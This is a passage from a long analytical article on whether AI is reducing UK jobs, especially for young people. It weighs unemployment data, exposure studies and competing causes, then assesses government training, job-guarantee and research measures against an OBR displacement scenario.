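Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 was 16.1% in the last three months of 2025. This was a ten-year high, though the rate was higher between 2009 and 2015, according to Full Fact's *Youth unemployment is not at its 'highest ever' levels*. In December to February, just before the interview, it was 15.8%, or 713,000 people, compared with 14.6% a year earlier, according to Student Times' *Youth Unemployment Rises Across UK as Job Market Tightens for Young People* (2026). Some of those people were students looking for part-time work. News reports often use the rate for people aged 18 to 24, which leaves out teenagers of school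 age. That rate was 14% at the end of 2025, according to The Week's *Why is youth unemployment so high?*.

The rates were higher after 2009, well before ChatGPT, so a weak economy alone can leave young people with worse prospects than they have now.

A broader measure counts young people who are not in employment, education or training (NEETs). It leaves out students who are looking for work but includes people who have stopped looking. *Youth joblessness hits record post-pandemic high* (Laleye, 2026) reports 1.012 million NEETs in January to March, 89,000 more than a year earlier. *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the number had fallen to 959,000, or 12.7% of the age group, by July to September.

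Things have improved for young people since Tomlinson spoke. But the number is still 17,000 higher than a year ago, and all of the increase is among people who are not looking for work. Their number rose by 22,000, to 596,000, while the number looking for work fell by about 5,000. Some who have stopped looking are ill or caring for relatives, but others may have given up because firms were not hiring.

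Youth employment also looks weak in sources that don't share the household survey's problems. *Why has the NEET rate risen?* (2026), a report from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, used payroll and benefit records and found that the recent fall in youth employment was approaching the falls during Covid and the 2008 financial crisis. There has been no comparable fall in national employment. In a June exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, Torsten Bell told MPs that employment was strong by historical standards and that there was a "structural challenge" for young people. Both statements fit the data, but only the first is about jobs overall, which is what the Treasury's claim covers.

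### Costs and weak demand

AI is one of several possible reasons why employers are taking on fewer young people. Employer National Insurance went up in 2025, the minimum wage has been rising, and weak consumer spending is discouraging firms from expanding. When the ONS asks about vacancies, smaller firms say they may not be recruiting because labour costs have increased. Businesses have also complained about new employment law. While the Employment Rights Bill was going through Parliament, City AM's *Whitehall pledges skills drive as AI wounds UK's job market* reported that they were particularly worried about letting staff claim unfair dismissal from their first day.

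The industries that have lost the most jobs support this explanation. Hospitality and retail, where many people get their first job, have lost 140,000 jobs over the past year, according to Helen Gray, chief economist at the Learning and Work Institute, in Vigar's briefing. Hospitality alone accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, according to the UK government's assessment published in January. Hospitality has low exposure to AI because language models cannot do physical work such as carrying plates or cleaning hotel rooms. A higher minimum wage affects it more than most industries because its wages are low.

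The tax explanation is incomplete, though, because employers pay no National Insurance contributions for workers under 21, as a minister reminded MPs on 9 March, according to Westminster Brief's *Unemployment*. The 2025 increase therefore did not directly make 18-year-olds more expensive to hire. It may still have hurt them indirectly, because a pub that pays more tax on its older staff may close early, cut shifts or shut down. The increase does apply to most graduates, who are usually at least 21 when they start work.

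Researchers have found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to weaken by about the middle of 2023, well before the tax rise, so the tax could have worsened that weakness but not started it. Interest rates are a more plausible cause, because they had been rising since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### How comparisons try to isolate AI

To get round this problem, economists compare jobs that AI could do with jobs that it could not. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, describes how he did this for Britain in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He listed the tasks in each occupation and counted a task as exposed if AI could do it in about half the time a person needs. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed. A firm's score is the average across its workers, so a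 software company scores high and a chain of cafés scores low.

He then followed both groups from before ChatGPT's release to well after it. If weak demand or higher taxes had reduced hiring by the same proportion everywhere, the gap between the groups would not have changed. A gap that opened after the release would point to something that affected only the exposed group, such as AI.

This comparison works only if nothing besides AI affects the two groups differently, and if AI does not affect the comparison group. In the invented example below, the high-exposure and low-exposure groups of firms each used to advertise 1,000 jobs a year. Weak demand then reduces each group's openings by 150.

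| What else happens | High-exposure firms advertise | Low-exposure firms advertise | Gap | AI's actual effect on openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 850 | 850 | 0 | 0 |
| AI removes 100 openings | 750 | 850 | 100 | −100 |
| AI removes 100 openings, and customers' savings pay for 50 new jobs at low-exposure firms | 750 | 900 | 150 | −50 |
| Interest rates cost high-exposure firms 100 openings | 750 | 850 | 100 | 0 |
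| AI removes 100 openings, and a higher minimum wage costs low-exposure firms 100 | 750 | 750 | 0 | −100 |

A researcher who saw only the gap between exposed and unexposed firms would reach the right conclusion in the first two rows and the wrong one in the other three. In the third row, new jobs appear elsewhere through Tomlinson's mechanism, which makes the gap larger. A large gap is therefore evidence of displacement if AI caused it, but it is not evidence against his claim about total employment.

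The last two rows are both realistic for Britain. Technology, finance and professional services are sensitive to interest rates and highly exposed to AI, so higher rates could produce an employment gap that looks like an effect of AI. The minimum wage has the opposite effect on the gap because it mainly affects restaurants and shops. Researchers who compare exposed offices with unexposed pubs may be underestimating AI's effect, since wage costs have been hurting the pubs.

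Exposure is also only a rough guide to how much firms use AI. The UK government cites International Monetary Fund estimates that about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could do or help with. The IMF thinks AI is more likely to help about half of those workers than to replace them, for example because customers want a person to be responsible for decisions. In July 2025, only about one in five firms used AI or planned to, and in the firms that used it, fewer than a third of employees did. Most exposed workers had therefore not encountered much AI at work when the main studies collected their data.

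London's workforce is the most exposed to generative AI of any UK region because it has so many office jobs in knowledge-intensive industries, according to GLA Economics' *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Greater London Authority, 2026). GLA Economics warned that this exposure did not automatically mean job losses. It also examined job adverts and business surveys, but still said the overall effect on employment "remains uncertain".

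### The evidence for damage

The most often quoted study of Britain is Klein Teeselink's, which King's College London released in October 2025. He analysed millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Vickers reports that firms highly exposed to AI reduced total employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%, and became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. Adverts for technical jobs such as software engineer and data analyst fell most, while those for sales representatives and other customer-facing staff rose slightly.

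Before ChatGPT, the exposed and unexposed firms had followed similar trends in employment, new openings and pay, which makes the comparison more convincing. Klein Teeselink also found that the later gap was concentrated in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage work, the two groups continued to follow similar trends. This counts against the minimum wage or the cost of employing low-paid staff as explanations for his result.

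The timing of the gap in job adverts could be explained by either AI or higher interest rates. Central banks had begun raising rates before ChatGPT's release, and the two groups still moved together at first, but higher rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect on hiring. The gap became statistically significant about seven months after the release, which is also when one might expect the effect of higher rates to show up in technology and finance.

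Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Vickers reports that the employment losses were almost entirely in junior posts, but a 5.8% fall in those posts could then reduce total employment by 4.5% only if junior staff made up nearly four fifths of the workforce. Either the study defines "junior" very broadly, or its two averages are not directly comparable. A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure (roughly the difference between an average occupation and one more exposed than five sixths of the rest) went with 3.9% fewer job adverts. According to the UK government's summary of the same research, however, adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months, and a temporary dip would be much less worrying than a permanent loss of openings.

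LinkedIn data have their own bias, because they cover professional staff better than warehouse workers or cleaners, and graduates who have not found work have less to put on a profile. They are probably a good source on who works at a consultancy but a poor one on what happened to the applicants it turned down.

The government's assessment also cites a simpler comparison by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that UK job adverts fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in less exposed ones between 2022 and 2025. If adverts in the highly exposed occupations would have fallen by 21% without AI, other causes account for over half of their decline. AI might explain the remaining 17 percentage points, but so might anything else that affected office work more than other work during those three years, and comparing two dates cannot separate these causes.

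Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey have since studied hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries. Adverts fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks exposed to AI, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The number of countries makes it less likely that a British tax or employment law explains the fall, but interest rates could still be a factor because they rose in much of the world at once.

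They also found that the effects depend on which tasks AI can do. If AI takes over the hard parts of a job, more people can do what is left, and pay tends to fall. If it takes over the easy parts, fewer people are qualified for the rest, and pay tends to rise. The second case may be good for experienced staff and bad for beginners, because firms often hire beginners to do the easy parts.

*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) addresses some of the weaknesses of comparing one firm with another by comparing groups of jobs within the same firm. If a bank cuts all its hiring because interest rates have risen, the jobs more exposed to AI and those less exposed both suffer, so the comparison removes most of that effect. The study used online résumés and related records from large companies in the United States and the European Union between January 2021 and October 2025.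 Early-career employment still fell after 2022, and it fell more in the more exposed jobs. The declines were similar in the US and the EU once firm-wide shocks were removed.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between software firms and cafés, but it cannot rule out a shock that affects only some jobs in a firm, such as a company having hired too many junior programmers in 2021. The measure of exposure is also questionable because Bagnoli and colleagues based it on the tone of news coverage about tasks and jobs. Journalists may write gloomily about AI and an occupation because employers are already cutting jobs in it. The scores had a correlation of only 0.58 with the standard measure, which uses experts' ratings of tasks. The sample also did not include Britain.

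The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, according to figures quoted in the government's assessment. The figure has no comparison group, and the assessment warns against attributing the fall to AI. The estimate also probably comes from a small number of people in a household survey, and the ONS says its survey was volatile throughout 2024, especially for small groups. Employment in this group probably did fall, given the fall in adverts for programmers, but 44% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

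### The evidence for little effect

Other researchers have found almost no effect. The most useful of these studies for Britain is by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who used detailed Danish records to examine workers and workplaces that had adopted AI, rather than those that could adopt it but might not have. The government's assessment reports that they found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even for people who used AI every day, and no change in how many jobs the adopting workplaces created or destroyed.

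If AI were already replacing many people, the effect would probably appear first in the workplaces that use it most. The Danish result is therefore serious evidence against the more pessimistic reading of the exposure studies. However, it dates from 2025, when most office workers were using chatbots that answered questions. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps themselves, are more often used to automate work than to assist with it. The study also cannot detect firms that stopped hiring because they expected to adopt AI later.

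A Finnish study described by Bagnoli and colleagues used records for the whole population. It found only small differences in wages and employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and these were not statistically significant. In the United States, the Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations was not changing faster than in earlier technological transitions and that the share of workers in exposed occupations was stable. It suggested that higher interest rates might explain the decline in hiring better than AI does.

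But the share of workers in exposed occupations can stay stable even if beginners are doing badly. In the best-known American study, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues used payroll data and found that employment among early-career workers had fallen by 13% in the most exposed occupations, while it was stable or growing in less exposed ones. If most people in an occupation are experienced and keep their jobs, a fall of that size among the youngest makes little difference to the occupation's total employment.

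All this evidence is getting old. Even the data used by Bagnoli and colleagues, among the most recent, end in October 2025. According to the government's assessment, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that pace continued, agents in December 2026 would be able to complete tasks four times as long as in October 2025. Studies that found little or no effect therefore can't rule out a larger one now.

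### Cuts without redundancies

Redundancy counts do not capture the kind of reduced hiring in Tomlinson's example, which can shrink an occupation quickly. If 12% of an occupation's workers leave each year and firms replace only half of them, the occupation loses 6% of its workers in a year without any redundancies.

The number of junior posts can fall even faster, because people are promoted out of them as well as leaving the firm. Suppose an accountancy firm takes on 50 trainees a year and promotes each after two years, so that it has 100 trainees at any time. If it halves its intake, it has 75 after one year and 50 after two. All the original trainees have been promoted on time, and the firm can truthfully say that it has not replaced any employees with AI.

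The exposure studies suggest something like this is happening. Bagnoli and colleagues note that the job reductions in the British research came from firms hiring less, mostly for junior positions. The people who would have been hired are hard to identify in official statistics. Some will be unemployed, but others will be taking another degree, working in a shop, or no longer looking for work. A graduate working in a shop counts as employed and so adds to the overall jobs figures.

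Vacancies measure weak hiring more directly, but they do not show its cause. The latest fall has been mainly among smaller firms, which blame labour and operating costs. Larger firms were more likely to use AI in 2025, when 36% of firms with at least 250 employees had adopted it, compared with 14% of those with five to nine. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the fall to be concentrated in large firms. This is one of the better reasons to think that most of the weakness in hiring has other causes, though AI could still be having a smaller effect on graduate recruitment at big employers.

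### Shafik, the minister and the critics

Minouche Shafik, an economist on the Prime Minister's Council of Economic Advisers, said at Chatham House in June 2026 that AI's effect was not yet visible in labour market statistics. She also said there was "a certain degree of alarmism", according to HRreview's *Labour market yet to show major AI impact on jobs*. She thought only a fairly small proportion of jobs could be fully automated. She added that some of the loudest warnings came from technology executives and investors who were "talking their book", meaning they had a financial interest in making AI sound powerful.

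She was right about the totals, but a modest effect could not have shown up in them. Her better argument was that AI had not yet produced big productivity gains. If firms were using AI to produce the same output with fewer people, output per worker should rise. When employment falls without that rise, it is more likely that firms are selling less or that labour has become too expensive. The OBR's October figures for each sector, published after she spoke, were too mixed to confirm or refute her argument.

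Klein Teeselink told Singh that his findings "could all just reflect uncertainty", which would fit the lack of productivity gains. Firms that do not know whether they will need junior analysts in three years may stop recruiting them now, before AI can do the work. Hiring might recover if the technology disappoints. In the meantime, applicants are no better off than if AI had taken the jobs, and neither the firms nor the country have gained any output.

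In a reply to the Labour MP Catherine Fookes on 16 November, published by UK Parliament, Andrew Western said there was "little evidence" of employers replacing workers with AI. That is fair if it refers to people losing jobs they already have, but Fookes had asked about entry-level opportunities. In its own January assessment, the government had found that job adverts were falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, though it cautioned that nobody had established the cause. Western said only that the government was monitoring the effects it expected AI to have on entry-level openings.

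Klein Teeselink is much more worried than Shafik or Western, though he accepts that his study does not prove automation. Young people in professional firms have traditionally learned the trade by doing tedious work for modest pay. He argues that if AI does that work, firms will later be short of experts who can check its output. That shortage would take years to develop, and even then it might not reduce total employment. It could also raise the pay of the people who did get trained.

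Firms have probably cut junior hiring more in well-paid occupations that are highly exposed to AI than elsewhere, and AI is a plausible cause of some of the difference. Hospitality and retail have lost more starter jobs, but AI explains little of that loss. None of the studies shows whether other employers have hired the people exposed firms turned away, which is what Tomlinson's example is about.

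The ONS plans to publish its first experimental statistics on movements into and out of payrolled jobs, including moves between industries, in late 2026. These could show whether people leaving office work are finding jobs in other industries. But the statistics will not include graduates who have never been on a payroll until an employer hires them.

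## The policies meant to make the claim come true

Tomlinson presented the new openings as something the economy would provide. Other ministers have been less willing to wait, and since January 2026 they have announced money for AI courses, subsidised jobs, apprenticeships and research into AI's effects on work. In November, when Fookes asked him about entry-level jobs, Western listed most of these measures in an answer published by UK Parliament.

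A government can help people find other work when firms decide not to hire them. It can warn early that an occupation is shrinking, so that fewer people train for it. It can teach people skills that other employers want, and pay for jobs or attract firms that will create them. It can also support people's incomes while they search or retrain, which keeps up their spending.

Training reduces unemployment mainly where employers are short of skills. Suppose ten people are looking for work and employers have four vacancies. If any of the ten could do any of the jobs, employers will hire four people, and training one of the ten affects only who gets hired. But if one vacancy is for an electrician and none of the ten is qualified, employers will hire three, and training an electrician raises that to four. Britain in late 2026 seems to be shorter of vacancies than of skills, since there are about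 2.4 unemployed people for each vacancy and small firms blame costs for their reluctance to recruit.

### Ten million workers

The measure meant to reach the most people is the AI Skills Boost, which offers free AI courses to every adult in the UK. On 28 January, seven weeks before Tomlinson's interview, Kendall raised its target from 7.5 million workers to 10 million by 2030, including at least 2 million in small and medium-sized businesses (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). She also announced £27 million for technology jobs in that speech, so the main new measure in Reeves's list of jobs measures in the Mais lecture was the AI Economics Institute.

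Kendall said in January that the programme had delivered over 1 million courses, and told the AI Adoption Summit, a government event for business leaders, in June that the figure had reached 1.7 million by April. The target is to train 10 million workers by the end of 2030, but one person can take several courses, so the number of people trained may be well below 1.7 million. If each course had gone to a different worker, meeting the target would take about 150,000 more a month, which is slower than the pace the two figures suggest. Neither the target nor the course count shows whether anyone got a job or a pay rise as a result.

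According to Gresham College's *Professor Daniel Susskind advises Government's new AI and Future of Work Unit*, some courses can take around 20 minutes, cover tasks such as drafting text and routine administration, and lead to a virtual badge. Others last six weeks or are workshops for people in marketing or finance. Kendall called the whole plan the biggest of its kind since Harold Wilson's government founded the Open University, but the Open University awards degrees that take years. A 20-minute session may help an office worker get more out of a chatbot, but it will not train a redundant paralegal for a new trade such as electrical work.

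Kendall argued that employers are more likely to hire people with AI skills, and pay them more. That may be true while such skills are fairly scarce, but a badge that 10 million people hold will not give any of them much of an advantage. The courses also teach people to do their existing work faster, so they partly serve to speed up adoption. If they succeed, firms will need fewer hours to produce the same output, and the effect on jobs will again depend on how much more customers buy.

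The £27 million is for TechLocal, which Kendall said would use training and work experience to move people, "in particular women", into entry-level technology jobs. (Gresham College links the money to the free courses instead, but Kendall was the minister responsible.) TechLocal is closer to what a displaced worker needs, but it is small. If each place cost £5,000, the money would pay for 5,400 people. Training people for technology jobs is also risky, because Klein Teeselink's British study found that adverts for software engineers and data analysts fell more than most.

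In June, Kendall added several measures for young people. School leavers in the North West with few or no qualifications can take a free summer course in basic AI skills, and everyone who completes it is guaranteed an apprenticeship with companies such as JD Sports and BAE Systems. The government plans to extend the programme to the rest of the country in 2027. It is also trying out AI job placements in the North East for young people who are out of work and education. The £187 million TechFirst scheme is meant to teach technology skills to 1 million young people, 400,000 of them in disadvantaged schools. Western said in November that the government was supporting over 400,000 young people through TechFirst, but this figure is so close to the June target that it may not be a count of people already trained.

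Older workers get less help. HM Treasury's *Chancellor backs young people into work by supporting jobs* (2026) announced in September that John Healey would restore the Union Learning Fund in England, with £15 million a year. Trade unions use the fund to help people, including non-members, get training through their employers in anything from basic maths to skills for advanced manufacturing. The fund used to provide 180,000 learning opportunities a year. At that rate, it would spend about £83 on each, which might pay for advice or a short course but not for training in a new trade.

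### Whether retraining works

The evidence on programmes like these is mixed, and the results depend heavily on when they are measured. In 2018 the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programmes from many countries. On average, the programmes made almost no difference to employment in the short run but had a more positive effect two or three years after people finished. Programmes that built skills eventually produced larger gains than those that only pushed people to look for work. A minister who judged a training scheme after twelve months could therefore scrap one that would have succeeded.

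Part of the delay comes from the time people spend in class instead of earning. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, comparing similar people whose applications went to stricter or more lenient officials. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 in income at first. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who had not, although by then their yearly advantage had disappeared. The result is encouraging, but the programme also extended people's unemployment benefits while they trained. It is therefore evidence for training and income support together, whereas the British measures mostly offer training alone.

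The best results come from American programmes that train low-paid people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz of Harvard and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings by more than a tenth, and in the best case by about a third. The programmes selected applicants carefully, taught them for weeks or months and helped them find work afterwards. The North West scheme is the British measure most like these programmes, because it connects trainees with an employer at the end. The AI Skills Boost is the least like them, and studies of much longer courses provide little evidence on whether a 20-minute one works.

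Most studies of such programmes also cannot show whether they raise employment "overall", because they compare people who took part with people who did not. If participants take jobs that the others would have got, the programme looks successful even though total employment has not changed. Bruno Crépon and his colleagues tested for this in France by randomly varying how many young, educated jobseekers in each area received intensive help with finding work. Those who received it found stable jobs sooner, but their gains faded and came partly from jobs that unassisted jobseekers would otherwise have got, especially where the labour market was weak. The programme had very little net benefit. Training might do better, since this programme helped people search for work and did not teach them new skills, but the people it served were much like the applicants in Tomlinson's example.

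### The AI Economics Institute

The AI Economics Institute provides early warning. The Treasury and the science department launched it as a joint research body on 8 June, and it has taken over the Future of Work Unit that Kendall set up in January. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) lists its data sources. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information about how they use AI at work. LinkedIn provides data on skills and hiring, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share what they know about how people in Britain use their systems.

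The companies' data could fill some large gaps. Most British studies measure which jobs AI could affect, while this data could show where firms are using AI and what happens to their staff. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, has also hosted some of the early research. The institute describes one study that used experiments on job tasks as a basis for estimating effects on the whole economy.

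The AI Economics Institute's prospectus is awkward for Tomlinson because the Institute, the Treasury's own research body, was planning to investigate in June what he had treated as settled in March. The Institute describes how the economy will adjust and how workers will move between jobs as "not yet well understood". It adds that existing models tend to rely on untested assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, where workers go and how demand responds.

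The prospectus also promises scenarios that cover different ways the economy might adjust, "not just different speeds of adoption". This partly answers Lord Pitkeathley's complaint in February that the government did not seem to have tested a scenario with net job losses.

But the Institute can only advise. The government describes it as "not a policy-setting body", and neither its founding paper nor its prospectus specifies a level of unemployment or a fall in hiring at which ministers would have to act. The Institute will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate, so it could give ministers a warning that the public never sees. The OBR, by contrast, publishes its forecasts whether or not they suit the Chancellor.

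A warning also has to come early to be useful, because training for a new trade can take years. Scenarios can cover a later period than indicators of current hiring, but ministers may find it hard to justify spending money on the basis of a scenario.

The funding is modest. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the October Budget, promised £10 million a year to understand how AI will reshape jobs and industry. Koopman (2026), in *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package*, reports that this includes an extra £23 million over three years for the Institute. The £23 million is less than 4% of a package worth more than £600 million, in which Healey also allocated £165 million to defending against biological threats and £120 million to the AI Security Institute. Research costs less than laboratories, so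 a small budget need not mean that the Treasury is uninterested, but it pays only for research on displaced workers, not for helping them.

Johnson seems more worried than the ministers who appointed him. According to Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI*, a summary of a Financial Times report, he warned that companies are using AI mainly to cut staff, and that younger workers and people on lower middle incomes face the most disruption. He thought the outcome would be better if firms used AI to create new tasks for people.

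A second body, the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, focuses on first jobs. Kendall announced it in June with an initial £20 million. It brings together unions and employers to work out how entry-level work is changing and how firms could redesign it. It is starting with digital and technology jobs, and its first report was due in the autumn. If it persuades firms to keep hiring beginners, it will act earlier than any training scheme, because the applicants will not need to find another employer. But firms can ignore its advice, and redesigning a job for someone inexperienced costs money that a competitor may choose not to spend.

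The AI taskforce, which the government launched in July under the AI minister, has a wider remit. Western described its purpose as driving overall AI strategy and unlocking opportunities for growth. Better coordination might help displaced workers indirectly, since at least three departments are responsible for the measures that affect them.

### Paying for jobs

Under the Jobs Guarantee, the government pays the wages of people aged 18 to 24 who have been claiming Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and looking for work for 18 months. It covers up to 25 hours a week at the minimum wage for up to six months, along with pension contributions and help with problems that make it hard for them to work. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government's Jobs Guarantee turns promise into paycheques for young people* (2026) reported in August that the first group had started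 at Boots, in administrative, shop and warehouse jobs. The department plans more than 90,000 such jobs by 2029.

The scheme was a response to youth unemployment in general, and it still has little connection with AI. Western said in November that the government was "developing" AI placements within it, so these had apparently not started by then.

The main drawback of the youth job guarantee for a graduate turned down by an accountancy firm is the wait. Business Standard's *UK govt to expand youth job guarantee program amid rising inactivity* (2026) reports that the scheme will cover all of Great Britain and that, from April 2027, young people will qualify after 12 months of claiming and looking for work instead of 18. Someone who started in September 2026 would qualify in September 2027. The scheme does not reach people who have stopped looking for work, who make up most of the young people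 not in work, education or training.

Britain tried something very similar between 2009 and 2011, when the Future Jobs Fund paid for six-month jobs of at least 25 hours a week, mostly for young people who had been unemployed for a long time. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated in 2012 that, two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in an unsubsidised job than similar people who had not taken part. That is a good result for this kind of programme. If the Jobs Guarantee does as well, its 90,000 places will lead to about 10,000 people having unsubsidised jobs who would otherwise not have had one. The net gain will be smaller if some of them take jobs that other applicants would have got.

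Other measures aim to create permanent jobs. In September, Healey said the National Wealth Fund, which invests public money alongside private investors, would use its existing capital to "create and support" another 130,000 jobs by 2030 in AI, defence, clean energy and other industries. A supported job may be one that already exists. Healey also promised mayors £100 million over two years, starting in spring 2027, to match young people with small employers who could take on apprentices. The Treasury said savings at the Department for Work and Pensions would pay for this and for the Union Learning Fund.

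The government expects AI itself to provide some of the work. It has designated AI growth zones, areas where it makes it easier to build data centres. In an exchange with MPs in February, reproduced by Westminster Brief, Kendall said that five of these zones were bringing 15,000 new jobs. According to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026), the Lanarkshire zone will support more than 3,400 jobs. Many of these jobs do not exist yet, and some will be in construction.

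A finished data centre needs few staff, and the government has tried to get developers to provide more jobs. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the Budget, asks them to create well-paid local jobs "that last beyond construction", offer paid apprenticeships and training, and favour British suppliers. The Treasury encourages all data centres to meet these conditions, but requires it only of strategic ones that want extra government help. It estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, which gives it some influence over developers. But it also needs them, and may not want to drive them away by demanding too many jobs.

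### Half a million people

The OBR's displacement scenario, with about half a million more people unemployed in 2030, gives a sense of whether all this is enough.

| Measure | What it does | Money | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economics Institute | Warning | £23 million extra over three years | Evidence for ministers |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | Warning and redesign of jobs | £20 million at first | Entry-level work, starting with technology |
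| AI Skills Boost | Training | Partly from companies | 10 million workers by 2030 |
| TechLocal | Training and work experience | £27 million | People entering technology jobs |
| TechFirst | Training | £187 million | 1 million young people |
| Union Learning Fund | Training | £15 million a year | Employees in England |
| Jobs Guarantee | Temporary jobs and income | Part of £2.5 billion for youth employment | Over 90,000 jobs by 2029 |
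| National Wealth Fund | Job creation | Existing capital | 130,000 jobs by 2030 |
| AI growth zones | Job creation | £5 million each to help local firms adopt AI | 15,000 jobs |

The target of training 10 million people is twenty times half a million, but most of those people will not lose their jobs, and the courses are too short to prepare those who do for another occupation. Schemes offering more than these short courses reach far fewer people.

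The job targets are easier to compare. If 30,000 people a year start on the Jobs Guarantee and each stays for six months, about 15,000 will be on it at any time. Adding the growth zones' 15,000 jobs and the National Wealth Fund's 130,000 gives 160,000, or about a third of half a million. This count is generous because it treats every supported job as new and assumes that displaced office workers could take jobs in shipyards and wind farms.

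Spending more would not by itself lower unemployment for good, because the extra unemployment in the OBR's scenario is structural and does not come from weak demand. If the government paid for 160,000 jobs, many employers would compete for workers who already had jobs. Wages and prices would rise faster, the Bank of England would probably raise interest rates, and other firms would hire less. To have a lasting effect, the measures would have to make people employable whom firms would not otherwise hire. The Jobs Guarantee and the apprenticeships are designed to do this, but an investment in a factory that recruits experienced engineers does much less of it.

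Expanding the Jobs Guarantee to cover everyone in the scenario would be expensive but possible. At the 2026 minimum wage of £12.71 an hour for people aged 21 and over, a six-month place costs about £8,300 in wages. Keeping half a million people in such jobs all year would cost about £8.3 billion, before any savings on benefits. That is close to the £9 billion a year that the scenario already adds to borrowing. The jobs would be part-time and on the minimum wage, so a displaced accountant would still be much worse off.

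The largest gap is in income support. Nothing on Western's list pays a 45-year-old who has lost an office job to spend a year retraining. Most of the new money for people out of work goes to those under 25. This fits the evidence so far, because hiring cuts have mainly affected that age group. It would fit less well if firms began to dismiss experienced staff.

Ministers have also tried to speed up adoption. In June, Kendall announced a package worth over £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, ten times the Early Careers Jobs Alliance's initial funding. At the same summit Reeves launched a service to advise companies on how existing regulations apply to AI, beginning with legal services (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). Kendall had said in January that people were worried about entry-level graduate jobs in fields including law. On Tomlinson's argument, faster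 adoption does not conflict with protecting jobs, because adoption creates the new opportunities. If he is wrong about the timing, the government will have brought forward job losses before it has built much to deal with them.

### What ministers have said since

Tomlinson's assurance was not typical of the government even at the time. In her January speech, Kendall said she wanted to "level with the public" and added, "Some jobs will go. Others will be created in their place." The second sentence is close to what Tomlinson said later, but she did not promise that as many jobs would be created as lost. When a Labour MP asked her on 4 February about AI's effect on the level of employment, she replied that AI was creating and changing jobs but "will also displace jobs", and said nothing about the total.

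Lord Leong spoke of "planning for all possible outcomes" three weeks later. In the same debate, published by Parallel Parliament, he accepted that AI would replace some work and said that new jobs would appear at the same time. He added that technology had been affecting people for fifty years and that "we have risen above it", a vaguer version of Tomlinson's historical argument. On 3 March Kendall told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that "change is inevitable but the consequences are not" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026), implying that the government still has to bring about the outcome.

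Thirteen days after Tomlinson's interview, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, answered a parliamentary question asking for the government's assessment of AI's impact on employment over the next five years, the same period for which Tomlinson had cited official forecasts. In his answer, published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan described training and research but gave no forecast.

By June, ministers were emphasising the need to manage the change. Reeves told a summit that she was "not naive about the challenges" and that the government had to "manage the transition carefully". Kendall told the same summit that "some jobs are at risk", and that a clear majority of the public expected AI to remove more jobs than it created or improved. She said this mattered because worried people would be slower to adopt AI. A government that wants fast adoption therefore has a reason to reassure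 people, whether or not the reassurance is accurate.

The government did not return to Tomlinson's confidence after the prime minister changed in July. Narayan, now the AI minister, said in October that the government should find a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Koopman reports that Narayan had also warned that Britain must not repeat the painful transition workers went through in the industrial revolution. Tomlinson had used the industrial revolution to reassure people.

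When he announced his Budget package, Healey said he understood and shared "the concerns of working people" and promised an approach to AI "that doesn't leave workers behind". Tomlinson's promise was about the total number of jobs. That total could rise while the government left many workers behind, as happened to the handloom weavers, or fall slightly without workers being left behind, if those who lost their jobs had generous support. Healey's promise is closer to what most people worry about but harder to check, because he did not say what he meant by leaving workers behind.

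The bluntest statements have come from people who have left their posts. Darren Jones was Chief Secretary to the Treasury, its second most senior minister, until September 2025, and *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (International Business Times UK, 2026) described him this September as a former Cabinet minister. In his lecture *A modern Britain* on 30 November, Jones (2026) asked what would happen "if productivity rises but employment falls". He cited Windfall Trust estimates that this could affect 1 to 7 million British workers and cost up to £50 billion in lost tax and £20 billion in extra welfare spending.

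Those figures are much larger than the OBR's, but the 7 million people "affected" may not all be out of work. The OBR's scenario costs £9 billion a year for half a million more unemployed people, or about £18,000 each. The Windfall Trust's upper estimate is £70 billion for 7 million people, or £10,000 each, so it may include many who would find other jobs, perhaps on lower pay.

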